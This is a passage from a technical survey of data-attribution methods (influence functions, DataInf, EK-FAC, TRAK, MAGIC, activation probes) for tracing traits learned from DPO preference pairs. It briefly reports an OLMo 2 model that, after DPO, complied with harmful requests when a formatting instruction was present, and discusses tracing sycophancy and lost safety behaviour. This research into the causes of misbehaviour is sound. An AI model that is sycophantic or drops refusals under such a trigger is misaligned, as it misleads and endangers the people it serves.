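In DPO, the margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-probability ratios. Write $g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the gradient of a response's log-probability. The reference model is fixed, so its probabilities vanish when one differentiates the margin:

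$$\nabla m_i = \beta\,\big[g(y_i^+) - g(y_i^-)\big]$$

The reference model therefore affects the pair's gradient only through the weight $1-p_i$, since $p_i$ is computed from the full margin. It also affects $H$, which depends on the $p$ of every pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that training with a version of the loss that omits this weight could make the language model degenerate.

Now let the target be the average margin on matched test pairs. Its gradient is also $\beta$ times a difference, between the response that shows the trait and the plain one. With $d_i = g(y_i^+) - g(y_i^-)$ for the training pair and $\bar d_{\text{test}}$ for the average of $g(y^{\text{trait}}) - g(y^{\text{plain}})$ over the test pairs, the score becomes

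$$I_i = \beta^2\,(1-p_i)\;\bar d_{\text{test}}^{\,\top} H^{-1} d_i$$

Zhang and colleagues derive nearly the same expression for a validation loss, but with a weight for each validation pair. They then simplify it by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix.

The score depends on how the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses differ. If both responses open with the same sentence, that sentence's contributions cancel. A pair can score high even if neither response displays the trait, which fits Blank and colleagues' result with the Qwen pairs. But because log-probabilities add up over tokens, long responses tend to have large gradients, and a pair containing one can score high for reasons that have little to do with the trait.

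A high score also means only that a pair raises this particular target. Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 training pairs into thirds by score and continued DPO on each third. Training on the highest-scoring third kept raising the average margin on held-out pairs, but the loss on those pairs eventually rose because some margins became very large while many others shrank. Training on the middle third improved both the average margin and the loss. They conclude that the highest scores partly reflect the particular validation pairs used to compute them. Someone tracing flattery could guard against this by scoring the data against two separate sets of test questions and keeping the pairs that rank high on both.

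### Pairs that the model already fits

The weight $1-p_i$ shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs with surprising labels have much more influence, other things being equal, than pairs that the model fits well. Koh and Liang point out that outliers can dominate the parameters for this reason.

In DPO, however, "fits" means that the model has moved toward the chosen response relative to the reference model. If the chosen response was already a hundred times more probable than the rejected one under the SFT checkpoint, and training hasn't changed that ratio, the margin is zero and the weight is still 0.5. The constant $\beta$ also shrinks the margins. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities must grow by a factor of about 22,000 to produce a margin of 1, and the weight is then still 0.27. For a 100-token chosen response, the ratio grows that much if each token becomes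 about 10% more probable.

The direction of a pair's gradient can matter more than its weight. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with larger margins tended to have more helpful scores despite their smaller weights, with a correlation of 0.67 on a small Llama model. A plausible reason is that pairs the model orders wrongly often have gradients that oppose those of the validation pairs, so their larger weights make their scores more negative.

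A pair can also have a low weight despite having a large effect on the model. Suppose that only one pair in the data bears on some parameter $w$, that its margin equals $w$, and that a mild penalty on large values of $w$ stops training at $p = 0.95$. Then $w$ is 2.94, and it would be zero without this pair. But the gradient is 0.05 and the curvature, including the penalty, is 0.064, so the influence estimate of the pair's effect is about 0.78. That is roughly a quarter of the actual effect, and the estimate is low because the model has learned the pair so well. When hundreds of other pairs support the same margin, a low score is accurate, since the model would have learned the same thing without this pair.

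### Ten pairs and one parameter

A reward model small enough to fit by hand lets us compare the estimates with exact answers. Its only parameter is $w$, and its reward is $w$ times the length of the response. It is trained on ten pairs in which one response is one unit longer than the other. The longer response was chosen in seven pairs, which have margin $w$, and the shorter in the other three, which have margin $-w$. The trait $T$ is the margin of the longer response over the shorter in a test pair with the same length difference, so $T = w$ and $\nabla T = 1$.

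Let $p = \sigma(w)$ be the probability that the model gives to the longer response. Each longer-chosen pair pushes $w$ up with strength $1-p$, and each shorter-chosen pair pushes it down with strength $p$. Training stops when $7(1-p) = 3p$, which gives $p = 0.7$ and

$$w = \ln(7/3) = 0.847$$

Every pair has the same curvature, $p(1-p) = 0.21$, so the average $H$ is also 0.21. A longer-chosen pair has the gradient $-0.3$ and the score

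$$I = -1 \times \frac{1}{0.21} \times (-0.3) = 1.43$$

Removing the pair should change $w$ by $-1.43/10 = -0.143$. An exact refit on the remaining six longer-chosen and three shorter-chosen pairs gives $w = \ln(6/3) = 0.693$, a change of $-0.154$, so the estimate is about 7% too small in magnitude.

| Edit | Longer chosen / shorter chosen | Refitted $w$ | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
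| Remove one longer-chosen pair | 6 / 3 | 0.693 | −0.154 | −0.143 |
| Remove one shorter-chosen pair | 7 / 2 | 1.253 | +0.405 | +0.333 |
| Remove four longer-chosen pairs | 3 / 3 | 0 | −0.847 | −0.571 |
| Add four longer-chosen pairs | 11 / 3 | 1.299 | +0.452 | +0.571 |

A shorter-chosen pair has a score of $-3.33$, more than twice the size of a longer-chosen pair's, because the model fits its label less well. The seven positive and three negative scores sum to zero, as they do for any target at a converged minimum without a penalty term, because the pairs' gradients cancel there. The sum therefore does not measure the trait, since a dataset can produce a strong length bias while its scores sum to zero.

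The scores are also hard to compare between traits, because a trait learned from a thousand pairs can be exactly as strong as one learned from ten, while the effect of each pair is a hundred times smaller. With 700 longer-chosen and 300 shorter-chosen pairs, $w$ would still be 0.847, but removing one longer-chosen pair would change it by only about $-0.0014$.

### Why single scores do not add up

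Removing four longer-chosen pairs leaves three on each side, so $w$ falls to zero and the bias disappears. Four times the single-pair estimate is only $-0.571$, which would leave about a third of the bias. Removing the four pairs one at a time and refitting after each removal changes $w$ by $-0.154$, $-0.182$, $-0.223$ and $-0.288$. The fourth removal has nearly twice the effect of the first, although the pairs are identical, because each removal leaves fewer longer-chosen pairs and so the next one changes $w$ more. The influence formula calculates all four effects as if the other three pairs were still present.

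The estimate would be even less accurate if all seven pairs were removed. It puts $w$ at $-0.15$, a slight preference for short answers. But the three remaining pairs all favor the shorter response, so $w$ would fall without limit.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives a correction for removing copies of a single example from a linear classifier's training data. The correction divides the summed estimate by one minus the share of the curvature that the removed copies supplied. Here four of the ten pairs supplied 40% of the curvature, so the corrected estimate is $-0.571/0.6 = -0.952$. This overshoots the true $-0.847$ because the curvature rises as $w$ falls, but it is much closer than the uncorrected $-0.571$. If near-copies supplied 99% of the curvature in some direction, the correction would multiply their summed score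 by 100.

Adding pairs produces the opposite error. Four extra longer-chosen pairs raise $w$ by 0.452, less than the estimated 0.571, because each new copy raises $w$ less than the last. Summed scores therefore tend to understate the effect of deleting a redundant group and overstate the effect of collecting more of the same data.

Summed influence scores may rank groups of examples well even when they get the sizes of the groups' effects wrong. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of examples for each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They made most of the groups internally similar to strain the approximation. The summed scores still ranked the groups much as retraining did, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, though they usually underestimated the effects. The researchers could not fully explain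 this result and constructed artificial data on which it fails. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that a group's influence can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every two examples in a group, based on how similarly the two affect the target. The term accounts for curvature in the target but keeps the linear estimate of how far the parameters move. When the target is $w$ itself, the term is zero. When the target is the loss on a test pair whose shorter response was chosen, removing the four pairs lowers the loss by 0.511. The ordinary estimate is a reduction of 0.400, and the extra term worsens it to 0.366. Their method still ranked groups more like retraining did than ordinary influence in all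 six settings they tested, so ten identical pairs may be an unfavorable test.

Errors of this kind do less harm when someone uses the scores only to choose which pairs to remove and then refits. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with Chatbot Arena in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. The Arena leaderboard comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one parameter per language model. They used influence to select the votes most responsible for one model's lead over another, deleted those votes and recomputed the ranking exactly. Deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first. Refitting confirmed every reversal they report, although the search can miss others. The whole procedure took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. Refitting a language model takes far more compute, but the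 same method of selecting pairs by influence and then refitting applies.

### What the derivation assumes, and what fine-tuning breaks

The derivation assumes that the trained parameters minimize the loss, that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, and that the change to the data is small. The ten-pair model satisfies the first two conditions, so the errors there come entirely from the size of the change. Fine-tuning a language model violates more of these conditions.

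The loss is smooth, because $-\log\sigma(m)$ has derivatives of every order, but convergence is less certain. Min and colleagues trained their reward models for four passes over the data. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model with low-rank adapters for three passes over roughly 8,500 pairs of short summaries. If training stops early, $\nabla R$ is not zero and step 2 of the derivation leaves an extra term, $-H^{-1}\nabla R$, which is roughly how much the parameters would still change with more training. This term is the same for every pair, so the influence formula leaves it out. Longer training does not always solve the problem. If a model can fit every recorded label, as it could if all ten pairs favored the longer response, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow and has no minimum.

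The Hessian of a single pair's loss shows where convexity fails:

$$\nabla^2 \ell_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i \nabla m_i^\top - (1-p_i)\,\nabla^2 m_i$$

The first term is never negative in any direction. The second is zero when the margin is a linear function of the parameters, as in the ten-pair model, but in a neural network it can have either sign. The loss may then curve downward in some directions, and the parameters need not be at a minimum. With low-rank adapters, multiplying the matrix $B$ and dividing $A$ by the same factor leaves their product unchanged, so the loss is flat along that path and the Hessian has no inverse at a minimum.

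*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix, which is to drop the Hessian's second term and dampen what remains. Dropping the term leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix, and damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias kept the full Hessian and used only damping, with $\lambda = 0.01$.

Damping also changes the scores. Adding 0.01 makes little difference in a direction with a curvature of 0.21, but it cuts the inverse curvature from 10,000 to about 99 in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001. Directions with so little curvature are often ones that few training pairs affect, so damping can hide the pairs responsible for a rare trait.

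A non-convex loss can also have many minima, and the starting point and data order affect which one training reaches. The influence formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects for an image classifier that had not converged, but they measured the actual effects by removing each example and continuing training from the finished model. Counterfactual retraining starts again from the SFT checkpoint, so it may reach a different minimum.

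Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated these sources of error in networks much smaller than today's language models. Most of the mismatch with retraining came from the different starting point, the damping and the lack of convergence. The straight-line approximation contributed much less when they removed one example, but its error rose sharply as they removed more. They argue that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the finished model would change if one example counted less, while the model's parameters and its predictions on the training data stayed close to their current values.

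Bae and colleagues consider that answer good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples. It is less suited to predicting how much of a trait will remain after the data is edited, because retraining from the SFT checkpoint doesn't keep the model close to its old predictions, and the model can learn the same trait again from the remaining pairs.

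## Approximating influence on billion-parameter models

The influence formula places the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ between two gradients, and for a language model that matrix is far too large to compute. With $P$ trainable parameters, the Hessian has $P^2$ entries. Min and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters on Llama-3-8B, but these have 42 million parameters, so the Hessian would have about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ entries and take up seven petabytes. Inverting it would take on the order of $P^3$ operations, or roughly $7 \times 10^{22}$.

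Fortunately, the formula doesn't require the inverse itself. Zhu and Cangelosi split the calculation into two steps. The first finds a single vector,

$$s = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla T$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\lambda$ is the damping. The second takes the dot product of $s$ with each pair's gradient, so that $I_i = -s^\top \nabla \ell_i$. A trait normally has one target, such as the average margin over all the test pairs, so one vector $s$ serves the whole dataset. The approximations differ in how they find $s$ and in how they cope with a hundred thousand gradients of 42 million numbers each.

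### Gradient similarity and LESS

The approximation that needs the least compute ignores curvature and sets $s = \nabla T$, as Zhang and colleagues did for DPO. A pair scores high if a training step on it would move the parameters in the direction that strengthens the trait. This takes one gradient per pair, but it ignores how sharply the loss on the other pairs would rise as the parameters move.

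Suppose the loss has a curvature of 0.2 along a direction that many pairs affect and 0.002 along one that few pairs affect, and the target depends equally on both. Pair A has a gradient of 0.3 along the first direction, and pair B has a gradient of 0.1 along the second. Gradient similarity scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.1, but dividing by the curvature gives 1.5 for A and 50 for B. Pairs that contribute to a rare trait are likely to resemble B.

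TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these dot products over several checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate. LESS adapts TracIn to instruction tuning with two changes. One concerns the optimizer. Language models usually train with Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient ($m$) and squared gradient ($v$) and divides one by the square root of the other. The step that pair $i$ would cause is therefore not proportional to its gradient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, write it as

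$$\Gamma_i = \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat m_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are the two averages after including the pair's gradient, with a correction for their starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. LESS compares $\Gamma_i$ with the target gradient. It needs Adam's averages from the moment of training, and it has to make the adjustment before any compression that mixes parameters together.

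The other change is to use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors instead of their dot product. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), this stops long answers from dominating through the size of their gradients. A preference pair's gradient is $-(1-p_i)\nabla m_i$, where $m_i$ is the pair's margin. Because the cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length, it also removes the weight $1-p_i$ when the gradients are unadjusted. A pair that the model already fits then gets the same score as a surprising pair whose gradient has the same direction. That helps when the model has learned something thoroughly from a single pair, but it overrates a pair when hundreds of others support the same margin.

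### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

A computer can multiply $G$ by a vector without writing out $G$, though each product takes at least as much compute as a gradient. Conjugate gradient uses these products to solve $(G+\lambda I)s = \nabla T$. It starts from a guess, computes how far the two sides differ, and moves $s$ to reduce the difference, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it needs as many steps as the matrix has distinct curvatures, so the example with pairs A and B would take two steps. A language model has far more distinct curvatures, so in practice the solver is stopped early.

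Zhu and Cangelosi note that conjugate gradient assumes a positive-definite matrix computed from the full dataset, so every step requires a pass over all the pairs. This was practical for Fein and Aranguiz-Dias because their dataset was small, but the full Hessian they used may not have been positive definite, even with damping.

LiSSA works with small random batches instead. It starts from $r_0 = \nabla T$ and repeats

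$$r_j = \nabla T + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is the curvature estimated on one batch and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Multiplying the final $r_j$ by $\alpha$ gives $s$. If $\alpha$ times the damped curvature is 0.01 in some direction, each iteration removes 1% of the remaining error there, and getting within 1% of the answer takes about 460 iterations. Zhu and Cangelosi report that LiSSA often needs thousands. The flattest directions converge last, so stopping early acts like extra damping.

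### DataInf

DataInf avoids iteration by changing the order of two operations. Let $v_j = \nabla \ell_j$ be the gradient of pair $j$, and use the average of $v_j v_j^\top$ as the curvature matrix. The correct procedure would average these matrices over all the pairs, add the damping and then invert. DataInf adds the damping to each pair's matrix, inverts each one separately and averages the inverses. Each separate inverse has a short formula, and together they give

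$$s \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\nabla T - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{v_j^\top \nabla T}{\lambda + v_j^\top v_j}\, v_j\right]$$

This expression contains only dot products and sums of gradients. However, it averages inverses instead of inverting the average, which gives a larger result. In the ten-pair model with one parameter, the squared gradients are 0.09 for seven pairs and 0.49 for three. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the correct damped inverse is $1/0.22 = 4.5$, and DataInf gives 7.6. Every score is 67% too large, but the ranking doesn't change because there is only one parameter.

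With many parameters, the ranking can change too. Compared with gradient similarity, the correct inverse shrinks by more than half every direction whose curvature exceeds $\lambda$. DataInf can shrink at most one direction that much, or one per layer if it treats layers separately, because the fractions by which it shrinks different directions sum to less than one. So when gradients spread over many directions, DataInf is close to plain gradient similarity. Min and colleagues point out that the known worst-case bound on its error grows with the square of a layer's size, and that nobody can measure the actual error on a large language model because the exact calculation is infeasible.

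### Fitting 100,000 gradients on a disk

DataInf uses each pair's gradient twice, first to build $s$ and then to score the pair. Storing the gradients would halve the gradient computation, but a gradient of 42 million numbers takes about 160 MB, so 100,000 pairs would need 16 TB. DataInf therefore computes each gradient twice.

Min and colleagues compressed the gradients instead, with a technique whose full name is one permutation, one random projection:

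1. Shuffle the 42 million numbers into a random order, using the same order for every gradient.
2. Multiply each number by a random factor, such as $+1$ or $-1$, again the same for every gradient.
3. Cut the result into 65,536 equal bins of about 640 numbers and add up each bin.

Each gradient shrinks to 256 KB, and all 100,000 take about 26 GB. Dot products are approximately preserved because matching numbers in two gradients get the same random sign, which cancels when they are multiplied. Products of mismatched numbers within a bin have random signs and average out to zero, but leave some noise. With 65,536 bins, the cosine between two unrelated gradients has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or about 0.004. A pair whose true cosine with the target is 0.02 will stand out clearly, but one at 0.002 won't.

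For 100,000 pairs and 1,000 test pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf. The saving is larger for a second trait, such as sycophancy after length, because tracing it requires only the gradients of the new test pairs and another minute or two, whereas DataInf would have to start over. Min and colleagues used compressed gradients for their tests on planted length and sycophancy labels.

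### EK-FAC

EK-FAC keeps much more of the curvature by exploiting the structure of a network's layers. At each token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of the layer's input $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. The curvature of the layer is an average over combinations of the two, and the approximation replaces it with a product of separate averages:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

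The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two small matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, as in the smallest GPT-2, storing the full curvature matrix would take 22 TB, while storing the two factors takes 40 MB.

The approximation described so far is K-FAC, and EK-FAC adds a correction to its eigenvalues. The method finds the principal directions of both factors, rotates the gradients into those directions and measures how much the gradients vary along each. These measurements replace the eigenvalues implied by the product of the factors. EK-FAC still ignores curvature that links one layer to another, and its directions are right only if inputs and output gradients vary roughly independently.

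Memory is also a constraint because the factors and their decompositions can take many times more space than the model. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters with eight 80-gigabyte-class GPUs, and plain gradient similarity on models of up to 72 billion with the same machine. ASTRA (2025) uses EK-FAC as a starting approximation for an iterative solver, which then needs fewer steps. The October 2026 release of EleutherAI's *Bergson* includes a version that uses conjugate gradient.

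### TRAK and random projections

TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to $D$ numbers, then inverts the much smaller $D \times D$ curvature matrix of the projected gradients. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the model parameters near their trained values. To reduce noise, it averages the scores over $k$ trained models or checkpoints, so it needs $k$ gradients per pair.

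A larger $D$ preserves more information, but the stored gradients grow with $D$ and the curvature matrix with $D^2$. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at roughly 100,000 numbers per layer and reports that reading gradients from disk took 96% of the time in an earlier projection method. LoRIF arranges each layer's projected gradient as a grid and stores only a column and a row whose product approximates it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this format to trace the loss of safety behavior back to training documents, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

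This, together with a compact form of the curvature matrix, cut the time to score 233,000 examples against 1,000 queries from 211 seconds to 7. Li and colleagues applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. A preference pair combines the gradients of two different responses, so a single row and column might lose more information for preference pairs than for ordinary text.

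### Datamodels

Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace gradients with brute force. One draws many random subsets of the training data, say half of the pairs each time, trains a model on every subset $S$ and measures the trait in each. A linear regression then finds the weights that best fit

$$T(S) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much including pair $i$ changes the trait, averaged over random choices of the other pairs. The method mainly assumes that the effects of pairs add up, and it doesn't assume convergence or a convex loss. It can also use judged frequency as the target.

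This approach requires many training runs. With 100,000 pairs, the regression has 100,001 unknowns, so ordinary least squares needs at least that many runs. Comparing the average trait with and without a given pair doesn't reduce the number. If all the pairs have effects of similar size, the random presence of the others makes the trait vary by about 158 times the effect of one pair, and averaging that variation down to the size of the effect also takes about 100,000 runs. At an hour per run, that is more than 11 years on one machine. A regression that assumes most weights are zero can work with fewer runs, but the number would still be large.

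No one appears to have published a datamodel for preference comparisons. A coarser version would be feasible, for example with one weight for each of the 512 groups of pairs that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci, but it couldn't distinguish pairs within a group.

### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the influence of each example without a Hessian. Training is a long sequence of small calculations, so the final value of the target is a function of how much each example counted, and one can differentiate that function exactly:

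1. Train the model with a fixed starting point and data order, saving the optimizer's state along the way.
2. Compute the gradient of the target at the final parameters.
3. Go back through training one step at a time. At each step, calculate how the target would change if each example in the batch had counted slightly more, then carry the gradient back to the state before that step.
4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

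The derivative is correct even if training stopped early or the loss isn't convex, and it accounts for Adam. MAGIC therefore predicts the results of retraining without a small share of the data far better than the approximations above. Each target takes three to five times as much compute as training. With one target and a small image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but they are faster when there are many targets.

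MAGIC is well suited to tracing a trait because one backward pass can handle a weighted sum of any number of test measurements. This works because differentiation is linear, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. An average margin over 500 test pairs takes no more passes than a single margin. To score every test item separately, they developed two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that estimate all the scores from a smaller number of well-chosen combinations of measurements. They tested both on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

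Storage for the saved states is manageable too. Quirke and colleagues describe a scheme that saves about as many states as the square root of the number of training steps and recomputes the rest. One pass over OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs in batches of 128 would take about 2,030 steps, so the scheme would save about 45 states. With a 42-million-parameter adapter, each state is about 0.5 GB, so all 45 would take up about 23 GB.

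The method requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must change the gradient only slightly. Many standard training setups don't meet this condition, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth variant can take work. EleutherAI's *MAGIC Attribution* recommends larger batches and gradient clipping, among other measures. The scores also describe only one training run, so covering other runs requires averaging over several seeds. They are linear estimates, so they become less accurate as more data is removed.

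The largest model in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests was Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on example answers. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, also used models of up to 2 billion parameters. The method does not depend on the next-token loss, and DPO's reference probabilities are constants in the calculation, but no published work seems to have tested it on preference pairs. An intermediate method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

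### Carrying scores from a small model to a large one

If a small model ranked training examples in the same order as a large one, most of these computing demands would matter much less. The best evidence comes from pretraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the tokens that made a 160-million-parameter model toxic. Suppressing the same tokens while training models of up to 1 billion parameters reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. All the models trained on the same text, so the experiment shows that tokens selected with a small model also affect toxicity in larger ones, but not that they reveal a pattern that applies to new data.

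No comparable result seems to exist for preference comparisons, and there are reasons to expect a weaker match. The weight $1-p_i$ depends on the margin, so a pair with a large weight under a 1-billion-parameter model may have a small weight under an 8-billion-parameter model that already fits it. The two models' SFT checkpoints may also differ in how strongly they show the trait before preference training. Scoring a few thousand pairs with both models and comparing the rankings would test the match with little compute.

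### Software

Two open libraries from 2026 cover most of these methods. Bergson, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, includes gradient similarity, EK-FAC, TRAK, SOURCE and MAGIC. dattri-LLM, from researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, includes TracIn, LESS and EK-FAC. It ran on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs.

Neither Bergson nor dattri-LLM documents support for pairwise losses. Quirke and colleagues list three losses for Bergson: next-token cross-entropy, KL divergence and GRPO, a reinforcement learning loss. GRPO can supply a gradient for judged frequency. dattri-LLM records gradients from an existing training loop without changes to its code, so it should work with DPO, although Liu and colleagues demonstrate it only on other losses. DPO code often processes the chosen and rejected responses as separate rows of a batch, in which case the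 user has to add the two rows' gradients to get the gradient of the pair.

DPO also allows a workaround that uses next-token gradients. A DPO pair's gradient is a weighted difference between the gradients of its two responses, so one can collect the two separately, subtract them and apply the weight $\beta(1-p_i)$. This works on randomly projected gradients too, provided that the tool sums over tokens instead of averaging and doesn't rescale each gradient to unit length. The curvature must also be computed from the combined gradients, because the next-token loss has a different curvature matrix. The workaround doesn't apply to reward models, whose scores aren't log-probabilities, but Min and colleagues have released code for using their compressed version of DataInf on them.

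The table compares the methods for a single target, with $n$ training pairs and $P$ trainable parameters.

| Method | Cost | Memory | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | One gradient per pair | A few vectors of length $P$ | Curvature is equal in all directions |
| LESS | One gradient per pair at each checkpoint | Adam's averages at each checkpoint, plus any stored gradients | A pair's Adam step shows its lasting effect |
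| Conjugate gradient | One pass over the data per iteration, then one gradient per pair | A few vectors of length $P$ | The damped curvature matrix is positive definite |
| DataInf | Two gradients per pair, or one with compression | A few vectors of length $P$, or 26 GB for 100,000 compressed gradients | The average of the inverses is close to the inverse of the average |
| EK-FAC | Two passes to estimate curvature, one to score | Two square matrices per layer and their decompositions | Layers don't interact, and inputs and output gradients vary independently |
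| TRAK | $k$ gradients per pair | $D$ numbers per pair and a $D \times D$ matrix, for each model | The model is nearly linear in its parameters |
| Datamodels | About $n$ training runs, fewer if most weights are zero | The list of pairs in each run and the resulting trait | The effects of pairs add up |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training | Saved optimizer states, about the square root of the number of steps | Training is smooth and the edit is small |

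## Scoring comparisons by activations or with a language-model judge

Gradient methods need at least one backward pass per pair and software that can handle pairwise losses. A less demanding way to rank comparisons is to score how closely each pair resembles the trait, using either the model's internal activations or the judgment of another language model that reads the text. Neither kind of score estimates what would happen if training left a pair out, but both can produce a useful list of pairs that may have contributed to the trait.

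### The difference-vector probe

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compares how DPO changed a model's answers with how the chosen response in each pair differs from the rejected one. If the two differences point in the same direction, the pair may have contributed to the change.

Let $h_t$ be the activation vector at one layer of the SFT checkpoint when it reads token $t$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The average over the response is

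$$a(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} h_t$$

1. For every training pair, subtract the rejected average from the chosen one: $u_i = a(x_i,y_i^+) - a(x_i,y_i^-)$.
2. Collect $K$ test prompts $q_k$ on which the SFT and DPO models behave differently, and average the differences between their answers:

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a(q_k,y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - a(q_k,y_k^{\text{SFT}})\right]$$

3. Rank the training pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

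$$c_i = \frac{u_i^\top v}{\|u_i\|\,\|v\|}$$

All activations come from the SFT checkpoint, including those for the DPO model's answers, so the vectors reflect differences between texts and not differences in how the two models represent the same text.

Suppose the layer has only two dimensions. On one test prompt, the DPO answer's activations average (7, 3) and the SFT answer's average (2, 1), a difference of (5, 2). On another, they average (4, 6) and (1, 2), a difference of (3, 4). Averaging the two differences gives $v$ = (4, 3), and four training pairs might score as follows.

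| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | $u_i$ | Cosine with $v$ | Dot product with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 0.98 | 22 |
| B | (3.4, 2.3) | (3, 2) | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| C | (1, 5) | (4, 1) | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (−4, −2) | −0.98 | −22 |

Pair B ranks first even though its responses barely differ, because the cosine doesn't depend on the size of the difference. Pair D is pair A with the labels swapped, which flips the sign of the cosine.

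Goodfire used the probe to trace a behavior in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the prompt contained a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit. To isolate this behavior, the researchers used Grok 4 to write 8,000 harmful prompts. They kept the 150 that produced a harmful answer only from the DPO model and only with the formatting instruction.

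Adding $v$ to the SFT model's activations at layer 20 made the model comply more often when the instruction was present and hardly changed its answers otherwise. This shows that the direction affects the behavior, but not that the high-scoring pairs taught the model that behavior.

The cosines on the real data ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a request for crude, explicit or mocking material and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied, but one of those requests was for a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. The direction may therefore represent compliance in general more than harm.

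$v$ also includes any other changes DPO made on the test prompts. When Goodfire clustered the similarities between ordinary chat prompts and training pairs, some clusters reflected new formatting or wordier greetings. If the DPO model's flattering answers are also longer, a probe for flattery will favor pairs with a long chosen response. Some of the overlap between $v$ and the training pairs may be common to most pairs, since *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that chosen and rejected responses have distinct average activations even in pretrained models. One could compute the same DPO-minus-SFT difference on neutral prompts and subtract it from $v$.

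Averaging also blurs together the different forms a behavior can take. Goodfire tried a variant that compares each pair with all 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest cosine similarity, so a pair can rank high by matching a single example.

### Persona vectors

The probe requires a finished DPO model, whereas persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, need only examples of the trait. A persona vector is the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and for contrasting responses that don't. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists evil, sycophancy and hallucination as the first three traits studied this way, and reports that adding activation along a persona direction can induce misaligned behavior, while subtracting it suppresses that behavior.

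Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe two ways to score supervised examples with such a vector. The projection difference is

$$v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

where $y$ is the training answer and $y'$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. Subtracting $y'$ makes sense because training on something the model would have written anyway changes little. The vector filter drops the second term, which avoids generating an answer to every prompt. On 1,000 examples, the filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference 142.

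In a preference comparison, the rejected response can replace $y'$. The score is then $v^\top u_i$, the dot product in the table above, and it requires no generation.

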